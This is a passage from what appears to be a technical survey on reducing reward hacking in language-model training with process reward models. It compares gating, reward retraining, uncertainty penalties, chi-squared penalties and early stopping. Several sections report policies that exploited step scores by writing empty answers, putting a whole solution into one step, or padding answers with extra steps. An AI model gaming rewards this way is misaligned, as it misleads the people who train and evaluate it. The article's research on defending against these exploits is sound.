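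One way to decide when to reduce a proxy's weight is to track the proxy score and true accuracy on the same problems, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does for two process reward models. If the score keeps rising while accuracy stalls, the weight is already too high.

### Letting the outcome control the step scores

A designer can also keep the proxy throughout training but let the outcome reward limit its influence. Some limit is necessary because training on step scores alone often fails. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained only on the scores of a PRM with human step labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical answers that the PRM rated highly. Replacing the human labels with labels from a PRM trained without supervision eliminated the empty answers, but the policy learned to exploit the scores in another way, by putting its whole solution into one long step.

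In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), the policy writes eight answers to each problem, and the method uses PRM step scores only if all eight are wrong, when the outcome gives no guidance. It then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that answer, and normalises these totals across the group. If some answers are right and some wrong, training is ordinary GRPO.

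Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without this gate. The table gives its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, gated | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, gated (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

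The gate mattered more than the method of assigning credit. With it, even the crudest use of step scores went from a serious failure to a small gain over GRPO. In a separate test, adding the final mark to every step score on every problem, at several weights, gave no consistent benefit.

The size of the gain is less certain. The paper reports improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative changes. In percentage points, the averages rose by 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model solved three of 30 problems instead of two. With the smaller model, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6%, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

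The gate also makes training depend on the PRM for the hardest problems, where its scores are least reliable. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt at 46% of the MATH problems and 83% of the problems in a harder set. On the harder set, the PRM's scores matched correctness poorly, and many correct solutions got low scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the accumulated scores for a problem doesn't change the advantages they compute. This rules out one exploit, but not padding answers with extra steps. If a stylistic habit adds 0.1 to every step's score, the accumulated score at the first step rises by 3 in a 30-step answer but by only 1 in a 10-step answer.

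*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps step scores active on every problem and uses the outcome to shift them. Each segment of an answer gets a PRM score between 0 and 1. The method subtracts 0.5 from this score, divides by 0.289, and adds the outcome advantage of the whole answer to every token. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, and half the group is right. A wrong answer then has an outcome advantage of −1, but a segment scored 0.9 has a step advantage of +1.38, so its total is +0.38 and training still reinforces it. This is useful if the segment was good, but it also reinforces bad segments that the PRM scores highly.

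With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PRPO raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 61.2% to 64.4%. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, so most of the gain may come from using the PRM at all. PRPO is also fragile. It starts new segments where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and accuracy fell to 29.8% with segments of equal length and to 2.4% with random segments. When Ding and colleagues normalised the scores within each batch instead of using fixed numbers, accuracy reached 64.0% and then collapsed almost to zero.

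### Retraining the proxy on fresh outcomes

A frozen PRM keeps rewarding an exploit no matter how often it leads to wrong answers. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a method that updates its reward model during training so that new outcomes can correct the model's errors.

The reward model builds on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that scores an answer by how much more likely it finds the answer than a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens:

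$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Developers train a sum of per-token terms to predict whether the final answer is right, then use each term as the score for its token. This training requires no step labels, and adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME trains its reward model on the outcomes of each new batch of answers. PRIME then updates the policy using both the token scores and the outcome rewards, with a leave-one-out baseline. If the policy starts producing a phrase that scores well but appears mainly in wrong answers, the reward model's next updates should lower the phrase's score.

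A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME improved by an average of 15.1% over the model it started from, which had been trained only by imitation. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven reasoning benchmarks while using a tenth as much training data. Neither comparison shows how much the token scores added, because outcome rewards alone would also have improved the starting model.

Retraining can't teach the reward model anything that the outcomes don't contain, such as whether a right answer came from a valid derivation.

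### When there is no outcome to trust

Lowering a proxy's weight, gating it, aligning it with outcomes and retraining it all depend on a trustworthy outcome reward, which long-term forecasts and policy advice lack. If a checker exists but has blind spots, all four methods pass its errors on to the policy. Aligning or retraining step scores on outcomes would also undo MONA's protection. These safeguards therefore fail on the tasks where designers most need proxies, so designers must find other ways to limit what the policy can gain from the proxy's errors.

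**Penalties for uncertainty.** Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one simple factual answer. Banerjee and Gopalan use the variance of these scores, $\sigma^2$, to limit how far training can move the policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\sigma^2(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

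Raising the probability of an answer uses up more of the limit $\varepsilon$ if the reward models disagree about it. In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, the penalty left the average reward at 4.64 but cut its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04. The penalty made little difference when the variances were similar for all answers.

The method therefore reduces the risk of a bad result without improving the typical one. Its theory assumes that the reward models' errors are independent and average zero. If all ten models overrate long answers by the same amount, that error doesn't make their scores differ, so the penalty doesn't protect against that exploit.

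**Staying close to a trusted policy.** Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on what the base policy does, and reward hacking as training on the proxy that leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. Write $G$ for the gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde G$ for the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Their theorem says that

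$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

The usual KL penalty differs in two ways. It compares only the choice of action in each state, so it can miss the effect of small changes that add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in KL divergence but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also grows slowly when a policy does more of something the base policy rarely does. If a policy does something a thousand times as often as the base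 policy, each occurrence adds about 7 to KL divergence but about 1,000 to $\chi^2$.

The table gives the true reward in three of the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, with higher numbers better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
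| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | not run |

For glucose control, the new penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. For pandemic policy it achieved only 11%, so staying close to the base policy can forfeit most of the possible gain. For the chatbot, which writes a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, and the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was no larger than the variation between runs.

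These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer without an outcome reward would have to set the penalty strength from an estimate of the correlation $r$. That estimate requires some trusted judgements, but far fewer than training would. With 100 independent judgements of the base policy's behaviour, an estimated $r$ of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04.

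**Stopping early.** *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how long training on a proxy can safely continue. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the true reward may then fall.

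If the designer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, the rule is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum rate. With a bound of 30°, the threshold is half the maximum rate. By then, some reward function within 30° of the proxy would start to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. Calculating when to stop takes a lot of computation in large environments, and the guarantee fails if the real angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than $\theta$.

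Readers of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that summarises the paper, questioned whether designers could know the angle between the proxy and the true reward. One argued that proxies usually fail because they break down completely in new situations, not because they are slightly inaccurate everywhere. For example, a bounty on dead snakes measured pest control well until people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle counts all states and actions equally, including those that a policy rarely reaches, so a proxy that matches the true reward only in familiar situations may still have a large angle. The angle is therefore small only if the proxy generalises well. The researchers suggest alternating between training and collecting more information about the true reward, so that a smaller angle can justify further training.
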